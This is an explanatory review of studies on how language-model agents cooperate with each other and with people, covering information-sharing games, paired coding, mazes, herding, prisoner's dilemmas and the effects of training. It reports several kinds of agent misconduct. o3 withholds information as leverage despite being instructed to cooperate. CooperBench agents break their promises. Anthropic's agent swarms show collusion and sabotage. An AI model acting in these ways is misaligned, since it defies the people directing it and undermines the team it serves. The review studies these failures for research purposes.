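Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tried to distinguish unwillingness to cooperate from inability. Ten copies of a model play company employees for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, such as "Q4 sales data", and each agent starts with a different set. Every agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces, and a public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as it likes.

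A finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it. An agent earns nothing by sending information but also loses nothing, because it keeps a copy, so a purely selfish agent would be indifferent between sending and withholding. Every agent is instructed to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate with the others, so an agent that followed its instructions would always send.

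The researchers wrote a simple program to find out how much a perfect team could achieve. It requests every missing piece, answers every request and submits every task as soon as it is complete. Agents request pieces in one round and can submit in the next, so each agent finishes two tasks every two rounds. At that rate, ten agents should finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. The program averaged slightly more, 204, because copies of the pieces spread and agents increasingly already held what a new task required.

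The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. With automatic requests, the system requests every missing piece for the agents, who decide whether to send it. With automatic sending, the system truthfully answers every request, and the agents only have to request the right pieces and submit their tasks. The table shows output as a percentage of the program's 204 tasks, averaged over five runs. The last column shows the percentage of requests the agents answered in normal play, which can exceed 100% because agents sometimes sent pieces without a request.

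| Model | Normal play | Automatic requests | Automatic sending | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | 108.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 87.7% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | 65.9% |
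| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | 77.0% |

Output in normal play was almost unrelated to the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a public preference ranking (r = 0.16), although eight models are too few to rule out a real relationship. The more capable o3 finished a third as many tasks as o3-mini. Both are reasoning models, as is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best. Only one of the eight, GPT-4.1-mini, is clearly a chat model, so the study can't show whether reasoning models make better or worse teammates.

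Automating either the sending or the asking shows that models can reach similar totals for different reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was poor at asking for what it needed. The three OpenAI reasoning models (o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini) had the opposite pattern, reaching over 90% of the ceiling when the system did the sending and less than 20% when it did the asking. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three withhold information even though they know how to do the task.

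### Why o3-mini did worse with automatic requests

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with o3-mini's behaviour in normal play, because an unwilling model should have been unhelpful there too. In normal play it answered 94.6% of requests and finished 103 tasks, compared with about 35 tasks with automatic requests.

Some of the fall came from unanswered requests. When requests were automatic, o3-mini answered 76.5% of them. If a task needs four pieces and each request independently has a 94.6% chance of an answer, all four pieces would arrive about 80% of the time (0.946<sup>4</sup>), compared with about 34% at a 76.5% chance. Agents can ask again in later rounds, so the real effect should be smaller.

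But with automatic requests, o3-mini also submitted only 60.7% of its own tasks for which it held all four pieces, down from 95.4% in normal play. Unwillingness to help others can't explain this drop, because agents earn money by submitting tasks. GPT-5-mini's results are even harder to explain by withholding. With automatic requests, it answered a larger share of requests (65.0%, up from 45.4%), yet its output fell by half.

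The changed flow of requests is a better explanation for o3-mini. Every round, the system asks the listed holders for every missing piece, whether or not the agents would have asked then. The agents may have received so many requests that they neglected their own tasks. Messages per finished task rose from 4.4 to 23.3, though partly because the agents finished fewer tasks. A fairer test would automate the requests but keep their number and timing close to the model's own.

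The agents' stated reasons also suggest that o3-mini was not withholding on purpose. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 "private thoughts" for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting one's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's thoughts, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and 0.1% of o3-mini's. The o3-mini teams did badly in this analysis, averaging just 27 finished tasks per run, yet the model hardly ever mentioned withholding.

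o3, by contrast, often treated information as something to trade. It wrote that one piece "will be a great bargaining chip", although the rules gave it no reason to bargain. These thoughts are not the model's hidden chain of thought. They come from a field in which the prompt told each agent to explain its strategy, and a model can give an explanation that didn't determine its choice. Still, o3 answered only 60.1% of requests, which fits what it wrote.

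The 94.6% figure for o3-mini is uncertain, because another table in the paper's appendix gives 70.5% for what appear to be the same runs. If the lower figure is right, o3-mini did not become less responsive when requests were automatic, and unwillingness explains even less of the fall in its output.

### Protocols, rewards and hidden scores

The researchers tried three changes to the normal game. First, they gave agents a protocol with instructions to request everything they needed, send what others requested, and submit tasks as soon as they could. Second, they added a reward that paid the sender $1,000 for each piece, a tenth of the value of a task. Third, they hid from each agent the other agents' earnings, system messages, and its own earlier thoughts. The table shows how many tasks the agents finished.

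| Model | Normal play | Protocol | Reward | Hidden earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

A small payment improved o3's performance more than exact instructions did, as the incentive-following account would predict for a model that had nothing to gain by sharing. Even with the payment, o3 still finished fewer than half as many tasks as the simple program. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 gained more from the instructions.

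Yadav and colleagues interpret the protocol as a remedy for incompetence and the reward as a remedy for unwillingness, but the two remedies overlap. The protocol also tells agents to send what others request, so it could change the behaviour of a model that had mistaken the task for a competition. The normal prompt makes that mistake easier to make because it shows each agent a table of everyone's earnings. Hiding the table helped o3-mini more than the protocol or the reward did, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse without it, perhaps because it used the table to follow the team's progress.

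### One agent or two

Giving the same work to one agent and to a pair measures the difficulty of teamwork more directly. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 652 programming tasks based on real open-source software. Each task consists of two features that can coexist but usually require changes to the same code. In the solo condition, one agent writes both. In the joint condition, two copies of a model write one feature each in separate copies of the code. They can message each other at any time but can't see each other's work. The researchers then merge the two versions, and the pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

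| Model | Tasks solved alone | Tasks solved as a pair | Share of solo performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 | 60% |
| MiniMax M2 | 236 | 91 | 46% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 | 87 | 63% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 | 30 | 68% |

The last column weights each difficulty level equally, so it differs from the simple ratio of the counts. Across all five models, pairs kept 59% of solo performance. The models that solved the most tasks alone did not keep the largest share, but Qwen3-30B solved so few tasks alone that its score had little room to fall.

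Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines but did not significantly raise their success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use. Plans were more useful than questions. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, the two agents' versions of the code conflicted 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% otherwise.

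The researchers also read 50 failed attempts to find out why they failed. In 42%, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. In 26%, communication broke down, for instance because an agent didn't answer a direct question. The most common failure resembles a failure of theory of mind, but the agent had already been told what its partner was doing and only had to use that information.

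However, part of the loss comes from the set-up. A solo agent can see and run all its code, while an agent in a pair has to trust a description of its partner's changes. Two human programmers who couldn't see each other's work would also make mistakes, but Khatua and colleagues did not test human pairs.

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler task with a better control. It tested 32 models on a six-by-six maze. When two copies of a model worked as a pair, each saw a map with about half the squares hidden, and they had to agree on every move. The score is the fraction of the distance to the goal that the agreed route covered. If the shortest route is eight steps and the pair stops two steps short, it scores 0.75.

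For comparison, each model also attempted the maze alone, first with the full map and then with both partial maps. About a third of the models did worse when combining the partial maps alone than with the full map. Nearly all did worse when two copies had to combine them through conversation, so split information alone can't explain the loss.

Some failures were basic. Two copies of Grok 3 misunderstood each other because they gave rows and columns in opposite orders. Stronger models tended to prevent such confusion at the start. In its first message, o3 defined a coordinate system, gave its starting position and asked for the missing squares, whereas GPT-4.1-mini explained only what the symbols on the map meant.

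The opening message had a large effect on scores. Working together, o3 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first but 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did, because o3 then partly adopted its partner's vaguer way of communicating. A single opening message from o3 also substantially improved the results of two weaker models that did the rest of the task on their own. o3 had seen only half the map when it wrote the message, so it could not have given them the route.

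Larger models and reasoning models generally did better in pairs, although Grok 3 did worse than Grok 3 mini. By contrast, o3 did poorly in the company game. One difference is that an agent that withholds information in the maze keeps itself from reaching the goal as well as its partner, while an agent in the company game loses nothing by withholding it. Reasoning may help models communicate when they have a stake in the result, without making them more willing to share information when they have none.

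### Larger teams

Adding agents can make coordination harder. On 46 of the CooperBench tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought another feature, as in the main experiment, some decline was inevitable, because more features had to work together. If features succeed or fail independently, a 68.6% success rate for two agents means each feature works about 83% of the time. At that rate, success would have fallen less steeply, to 57% with three agents and 47% with four.

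In the company game, doubling the number of agents to 20 also doubled the ceiling. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 79% of the ceiling to 73%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 65% to 51%. DeepSeek-R1's total output did not grow at all, so 20 agents achieved about as much as ten. (Yadav and colleagues also report a collapse in the share of ready tasks that agents submitted, but their figures for 20 agents equal the number of finished tasks divided by 400, which is a different measure.)

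These results are for models from 2025, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar weakness in models from the following year. Agents work together efficiently if they can treat each other as tools, with a defined request and result. They have more trouble with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear place in a hierarchy. In experiments with swarms of Claude agents, Anthropic found coordination failures, collusion and sabotage.

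Yet large teams of agents have done work that would take people years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days in the proof language Lean. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

The team organised itself poorly at first. According to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), early agents made quick progress but lost track of the project as it grew. The researchers then moved the work to a platform called Prove2Me, which represents the proof as a graph of theorems, showing which are proved and which still lack something they depend on. Code from the early attempts makes up only about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate.

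In November 2026, Martin and colleagues reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that 1,000 agents running an early version of that model reproduced a formal proof of the theorem, using general tools and a shared database. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that formalizing the proof took 30 hours. The improvement from 11 days can't be credited to better teamwork alone, because both the model and the team size changed.

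Formal mathematics also removes several problems that made pairs of agents fail in CooperBench. A theorem's statement specifies exactly what one agent needs from another, and Lean checks whether the proof is complete, so no agent has to trust another's promise. The Fermat teams are strong evidence that capable agents can complete huge joint projects when the work has this structure. To measure how well the agents themselves coordinate, researchers would have to compare them with older models using the same tools, or remove the shared records.

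### Copying the group

A good team member also has to use colleagues' judgements without simply repeating them. In the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, each agent saw the titles of 48 newly written songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of the 13 models, 1,440 agents did this without knowing other agents' choices. In eight separate groups of 720 agents, each agent saw how many recommendations every song had received so far. In eight more groups, the most recommended songs also appeared at the top of the list.

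The researchers compared each song's share of recommendations with and without this influence, using a measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* ln(*p<sub>i</sub>* / *q<sub>i</sub>*),

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is song *i*'s share in a group with influence and *q<sub>i</sub>* its share among independent agents. If the shares are the same, *D* is 0. Suppose there were only two songs and independent agents split their recommendations equally. An 80–20 split under influence would give a divergence of about 0.19, and a 90–10 split about 0.37.

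When popular songs came first, models with higher scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index tended to diverge less. The rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.851, where −1 would mean that the two orders were exactly opposite. Four of the five reasoning models diverged less than every chat model, and the exception was GPT-5 nano, a small model. When agents saw only the counts, the rank correlation was −0.551, just short of statistical significance.

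Hashemi and colleagues also compared the models with the people who took part in a 2006 experiment on music downloads. GPT-5 came close to the human level of divergence when popular songs came first, but Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far. In 15 of the 16 human groups, later choices moved closer to what people preferred independently. The models did not consistently correct themselves in this way, and even those that herded less did not reliably recover from a bad start. The comparison is only approximate because the human participants listened to real songs and could choose how many to try.

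Resisting a crowd isn't always good teamwork. The other agents in this experiment had no information that the current agent lacked, so ignoring them was harmless. In a team whose members have different information, a model that ignored everyone would also score well on independence but would be a poor teammate. Hashemi and colleagues cite a study of 23 models by Hussain and Nielbo, in which methods that made models resist wrong answers from peers generally also made them less likely to accept right ones. Reasoning made models better at both resisting wrong answers and accepting right ones on questions they could work out for themselves, but the trade-off remained on two harder tests of knowledge.

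### Working with people

When a person and an AI system work together, the pair often does better than the person alone but not better than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 review of 106 experiments that predates reasoning models, found that pairs outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect, but did significantly worse than the person or the AI, whichever did better alone.

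A newer review, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), found that the relative strength of the partners was the best predictor of whether AI helped. Pairs did much better than people alone if the AI was the stronger partner, but not if the person was. Pairs also gained more when they divided the work. A capable model is therefore useful on a team, but its contribution may come from its ability at the task rather than skill at teamwork.

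Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, separated these abilities in people. They analysed data from 667 people who answered questions alone and with an AI model, using item response theory, a statistical method common in educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability that someone answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*a* − *d*)</sup>),

where *a* is the person's ability and *d* the difficulty of the question. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and someone one unit above it has a 73% chance. Riedl and Weidmann estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI.

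The two abilities were distinct. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), which discusses the study, reports that allowing for two abilities improved the statistical predictions by about five times the standard error. The abilities could still be related, so good problem-solvers may also be better than others at using AI. People who were better at taking another's perspective did better with AI but no better alone, which suggests that theory of mind contributes to this kind of teamwork.

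People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers. Those who gained most on these questions also tended to gain most on the questions the AI could solve.

The study also compared two models as partners. GPT-4o raised people's scores by 29 percentage points, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B raised them by 23, about four fifths as much. A large difference in the models' general capability therefore made a fairly modest difference to the people using them. Both are chat models from 2024, and the comparison provides no evidence about reasoning.

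*Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how newer models decide who should act, which is one part of teamwork. A model and a person each controlled a figure in a maze, and the team succeeded as soon as either figure reached the target. On each turn, the model could move its own figure or give the move to the person, with or without suggesting a direction. The person's route to the target was two steps shorter than the model's, the same length or two steps longer.

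GPT 5.6 Sol, Qwen 3.8 27B and Command A+ solved nearly all such mazes alone. When the person had the shorter route, GPT 5.6 Sol and Qwen gave them the first move 82.5% of the time, and Command A+ did so 77.5% of the time. When the person did not have the shorter route, these models almost always moved their own figure. Command R, an older model that solved only 22% of the mazes alone, often involved the person, but who had the shorter route made little difference to how often it did so.

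Command R asked for help most often, so counting requests would have made it look like the most collaborative partner. The stronger models used the person more sensibly, but when the person was closer, they still wasted about one first move in five. Li and colleagues did not tell the models the distances, so a model that couldn't find the route couldn't tell whose was shorter. Command R's poor choices may therefore reflect weak navigation rather than a weak understanding of teamwork. The only human players were four of the researchers, who knew what the experiment was about.

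## Whether training or general capability explains the differences

Models that face the same payoffs often behave very differently. In the company game, o3's private thoughts were often about withholding information or gaining leverage. Yadav and colleagues found almost no such thoughts in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is also a reasoning model, or in Claude Sonnet 4. The stated incentives can't explain this gap, because they were the same for every agent.

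If general capability explains the differences, equally capable models should behave alike, whichever company made them. Newer and larger models should also differ from older and smaller ones in the same direction at every company.

Thinking before a choice could change the choice, in which case the same model should behave differently when thinking is switched on. Reasoning training could also change a model's disposition, in which case the difference should appear after that training, even when the model answers without thinking.

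The remaining possible explanation is the rest of each developer's training, such as the example conversations it uses and the answers it rewards. If this is right, a developer's models should resemble each other, and their behaviour could shift in either direction when the developer changes its methods.

### The same 38 games for 25 models

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. Ten of the games test cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included the number of rounds. The options were labeled with neutral letters and appeared in random order, so a habit of picking the first option can't explain the results.

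The models performed similarly in games of coordination, where scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, and in games of strategic depth, where they ranged from 0.54 to 0.90. In one game of strategic depth, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average is about 50 and the best choice is 33. If the others have all worked that out, the best choice is 22, and so on down to 0.

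Cooperation varied far more than coordination or strategic depth, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. An index of trust ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.06 for coordination, 0.11 for strategic depth and, calculated from the published rates, about 0.52 for cooperation. Models with similar strategic ability therefore differed widely in how often they cooperated.

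Cooperation also moved in opposite directions at two companies. At OpenAI, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% and then 6.3% for later mini models, and from 15.1% for an earlier nano model to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3.

Newer models from both OpenAI and Google are generally more capable, but cooperation fell in OpenAI's and rose in Google's, so capability alone can't explain both trends. Reasoning training may have contributed to OpenAI's decline, since GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano are reasoning models and their predecessors were chat models. But it can't explain both trends either, because Gemini 3 Flash is also a reasoning model and it cooperated twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

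Affonso's catalogue lists all three of these reasoning models as non-thinking. It does the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though users can't turn that model's thinking off. This labelling weakens the paper's claim that a model's developer predicts cooperation better than its reasoning capability does.

The larger models followed neither trend. GPT-4.1 cooperated in 53.7% of cases, GPT-5.3 in 23.0% and GPT-5.4 in 48.4%. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 56.2%, but its successor Gemini 3.1 Pro in 35.7%. A gradual increase in capability does not easily explain such large changes between neighbouring releases.

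### The last round

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, humans typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds, even though defecting is the dominant strategy when players know the round is the last. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated in the first round and the last two.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
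| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

The Gemini models cooperated while their partners could still reward them and then stopped completely, as the incentive-following account predicts. GPT-4.1 did almost the same, although it is a chat model. Three of the four larger Claude models still cooperated in more than half of final rounds.

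Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but concedes that they may not have considered how knowing which round is last changes the incentive to cooperate. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, Claude 4.6 also cooperated with generous partners in the last round.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved differently in the experiment with a shared stock of materials. Downes and colleagues found that when the stated payoffs had no effect on an agent's survival, Claude agents drew 17.7 units more in the final period than their mid-game average. The stock didn't limit what anyone received, but the prompt described a shared resource. A general commitment to cooperate until the end would have prevented this jump, so Claude's restraint in Affonso's games may depend on how familiar the task is or how the prompt describes it.

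### How much the developer explains

The best evidence that the developer affects cooperation comes from the nine larger models, which all played against scripted partners. The four from Anthropic cooperated in 69.0% to 71.5% of cases, and the five from OpenAI and Google in 23.0% to 56.2%. Each model played only once against each partner in each game, but the difference between the companies is large compared with the uncertainty.

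Across all 25 models, the developer is a weaker predictor. Grouping the published cooperation rates by developer accounts for about 40% of their variance, but dividing the models into seven random groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. Cooperation rates among OpenAI's models alone range from 1.5% to 53.7%.

Anthropic's small models also cooperated much less than its larger ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a cooperation rate close to 40% both with and without thinking. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training may produce more cooperation in more capable models. But the small models played against different partners than the larger ones did. Most of the smaller models in the study played against each other as well as against scripts, and some of those partners, such as GPT-5 Nano, almost never cooperated.

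The published figures make it possible to estimate how much this matters. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% after its partner had defected. For Haiku with thinking off, the figures are 68.5% and 5.1%. Opus's partners had cooperated in about 72% of the preceding rounds, but Haiku's in only 50%. If *p* is the share of rounds that follow a partner's cooperation, a model's expected cooperation rate is

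*p* × (rate after cooperation) + (1 − *p*) × (rate after defection).

This gives 68% for Opus and 37% for Haiku. If Haiku had responded to its partners in the same way but they had cooperated 72% of the time, its rate would have been 51%. The difference in partners could account for almost half of the 31-point gap. This is only an estimate, because partners such as tit-for-tat respond to what the model does, so Haiku may have caused some of the defections it met.

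The paper also describes its data inconsistently. It gives 54,560 trials for the smaller models and about 3,300 for the larger ones, but a total of 51,906. The counts for individual models add up to 51,906, so 54,560 may be the number of trials Affonso planned rather than the number the models completed.

Affonso attributes Anthropic's high rates to constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow written principles. Opus 4.6 used the word "fairness" 4.7 times per 1,000 words of reasoning, compared with 1.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.2 for GPT-5 Nano. This fits the explanation, but a model that cooperates for any reason is likely to write about fairness more often. Affonso acknowledges that the study can't separate the effect of constitutional AI from the effects of everything else Anthropic does differently.

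### More and less thinking in the same model

Same-weights comparisons keep the developer and the training constant. The next table shows the main results on cooperation, along with the experiment in which GPT-4o wrote out reasoning steps. Li and Shirado tested GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet; Affonso tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash; Tewolde and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash; and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested o3-mini.

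| Model and change | Measure | Less thinking | More thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 1 → 15 prompted steps | Cooperation, one-off public goods game | 96% | 33% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | Cooperation, one-off prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | Cooperation, one-off public goods game | 64% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | Cooperation, one-off prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 96% |
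| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | Cooperation, one-off public goods game | 99% | 93% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | Share given away, dictator game | 41% | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking off → on | Cooperation, ten cooperation games | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off → on | Cooperation, ten cooperation games | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning off → on | Share of possible gain, one-off games | 13% | 9% |
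| o3-mini, low → high effort | Share contributed, repeated public goods game | 46% | 63% |

Thinking changed cooperation only slightly in the Claude and Gemini models but eliminated it in Qwen3-30B. Prompting GPT-4o to reason in steps greatly reduced its cooperation, while o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort. The effect should not vary this much between models if longer thinking generally makes them selfish. More plausibly, training determines which considerations come up in a model's reasoning and how much weight they get.

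If each trial counts as independent, the margin of error on the small effects is about 5 points for Haiku and 4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a large drop like Qwen's is very unlikely for either. However, the models Affonso tested could write visible text before choosing even with thinking off, so the comparison may be between some reasoning and more reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash's cooperation had little room to fall because the model already defected in most one-off games.

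Thinking still affected other skills. It raised strategic depth scores in Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored higher than its sibling DeepSeek-V3. R1 also cooperated more than V3 (36.6% compared with 31.0%), whereas Li and Shirado found the opposite in one-off games. Most of Affonso's games were repeated, so cooperation could be rewarded in later rounds.

To measure the effect of reasoning training itself, researchers need the same model from before and after that training.

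### Cooperation at successive stages of training

Some developers of open models publish the weights from several stages of training. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) used such weights from seven families of small models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters). It compared each base model with the same model after supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) and after further training on preferences or rewards. Each group usually consisted of four or fewer copies of one model and played 200 rounds. The prompt gave the probability of another round as 99%.

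The table shows average cooperation when the models could see the last 40 rounds. In the donation game, each of three players can give up points so that the other two gain. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone benefits if at least one player gives something up. In the assurance game, a joint project yields more than a safe alternative if enough players join.

| Game | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference or reward training |
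|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Donation | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance | 87% | 76% | 78% |

Most of the decline in cooperation happened during supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. Cooperation fell least in the assurance game, the only one of the four games in which everyone cooperating is an equilibrium even in a single round.

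Training also made the models respond more to payoffs. When each player's return on a unit contributed to the public fund fell from 0.8 to 0.4, cooperation fell by about 3 points in the base models and 10 points in the trained ones. This fits the incentive-following account. But the models gave little weight to the future. When Liu and colleagues showed them a fixed record of past play and asked for one choice in the public goods game, the models contributed 73.7% of the time in a final round and 73.2% when another round was almost certain.

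The paper's main finding is that a longer visible history reduced cooperation more in fine-tuned models than in base models. When the history grew from two rounds to 40, cooperation fell by about 1 point in the base models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points after the later training. Liu and colleagues suggest that defections may lead to more defections, because a player who sees one responds with another, which then stays in everyone's record.

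Li and Shirado suggested that training on human feedback made chat models generous. The results give this idea limited support. In one-off public goods games, models cooperated about 9 points more after preference or reward training than after supervised fine-tuning alone, but the difference disappeared when the games were repeated.

The averages hide large differences between model families. With 40 rounds visible, the Zephyr model's cooperation rate in the public goods game rose from about 48% to between 84% and 91% after preference training. Three base models cooperated nearly 100% of the time, while the base versions of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 mostly stayed below 20%.

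### Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues followed one model family, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven stages, starting with the base version of Qwen3-8B. Later stages included separate reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and software repair, which are typical of reasoning training. The table shows average cooperation over six games.

| Latest stage of training | One-off games | Repeated games, 40 rounds visible |
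|---|---|---|
| Base model | 57.8% | 54.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.0% | 45.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on human preferences | 50.6% | 38.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on following instructions | 66.1% | 55.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 63.4% | 57.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on code | 59.9% | 55.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on software repair | 60.4% | 54.3% |

The three training stages on mathematics, code and software lowered cooperation by about 6 points in one-off games and 2 points in repeated ones. The stage on following instructions raised it by 16 and 17 points respectively. That stage rewarded the model for obeying explicit constraints on its answers, so the increase in cooperation seems to have been a side effect.

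Some forms of reasoning training may still explain part of the differences. Cooperation in one-off games fell by 19 points during supervised fine-tuning, which used examples that included worked reasoning. Kou and colleagues similarly traced OLMo 3's tendency to read "some" literally to training on written chains of thought, not to reinforcement learning on mathematics alone.

In another family, reinforcement learning on mathematics sharply reduced cooperation in one game. DeepSeekMath, a model specialised in mathematics, cooperated in about 35% of cases in the repeated public goods game after supervised fine-tuning, but in only about 4% after reinforcement learning. Its cooperation in the assurance game fell much less, from an average of 82% to 75%. The same kind of training had very different effects in the two families, perhaps because Nemotron-Cascade had already learned from human preferences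 and instructions. The models are small and each family had only one sequence of training, so the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

### Cooperation before instruction training

Chat models' generosity could come from the text they learned to predict rather than from later training. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) examined this in Llama-3-8B using the logit lens. A network processes text in successive layers, and the logit lens translates each layer's state into a provisional answer.

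In the base model, the tendency to cooperate exceeded 0.60 by layer 13, peaked near 0.99 at layers 27 and 28, and lasted through the final layer. The instruction-trained version also leaned towards cooperation in its middle layers, but turned towards the Nash equilibrium action in the final layer. Instruction training thus restrained an existing tendency. Downes and colleagues cite this as evidence that excess cooperation comes from pretraining, but note that it covers one pair of models and one game.

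Liu and colleagues' results make a general conclusion less likely. The base version of Llama 3.1 contributed about 98% of the time in their public goods game, but the OLMo 3 and Qwen3 base models rarely did. Base models also differ in their training text, so pretraining could be another source of differences between developers' models.

A base model's choice is also doubtful evidence of a willingness to help. The base version of SmolLM2, the smallest model in the study, contributed almost 100% of the time regardless of the return. But in the traveller's dilemma, where cooperating means claiming a high amount, its claims were near the bottom of the range. A model that understood both games and was willing to cooperate would have claimed more, whereas a tendency to pick the first option in a list, or to repeat what appeared in the record, could produce both results.

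### Training models to understand people

Researchers can test the role of training more directly by training a model on social tasks. Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) did this with two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, in *Social-R1*. They first wrote 800 difficult multiple-choice questions about beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions, knowledge and indirect language. Many include a twist, such as a change that one character doesn't see. Human experts answered close to 90% correctly, while o3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored below 61%.

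The models trained on 700 of these questions. Ordinary reasoning training would reward only the right answer and its format, but Wu and colleagues had noticed that models often chose an answer first and then made up reasons for it. They therefore also rewarded the reasoning itself. In simplified form, the reward for one response is

*R* = *F* × *L* × (*aA* + *sS* + *cC*),

where *A* measures whether the answer is right. *S* measures whether the reasoning proceeds in order from social cues to their interpretation, the characters' goals and a response. *C* measures whether each step agrees with the story. The weights are *a*, *s* and *c*, and those on reasoning grow during training. *F* rewards the correct format, and *L* becomes smaller if the reasoning is repetitive, too short or too long. Because *F* and *L* multiply everything else, a right answer earns little if the model rambles.

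After training, the 4-billion-parameter model beat Llama 3.1 70B, which is more than 17 times its size, on all eight benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model beat DeepSeek-R1 overall and on several individual benchmarks. Targeted training can therefore make up for a large difference in size, at least on tests of this kind.

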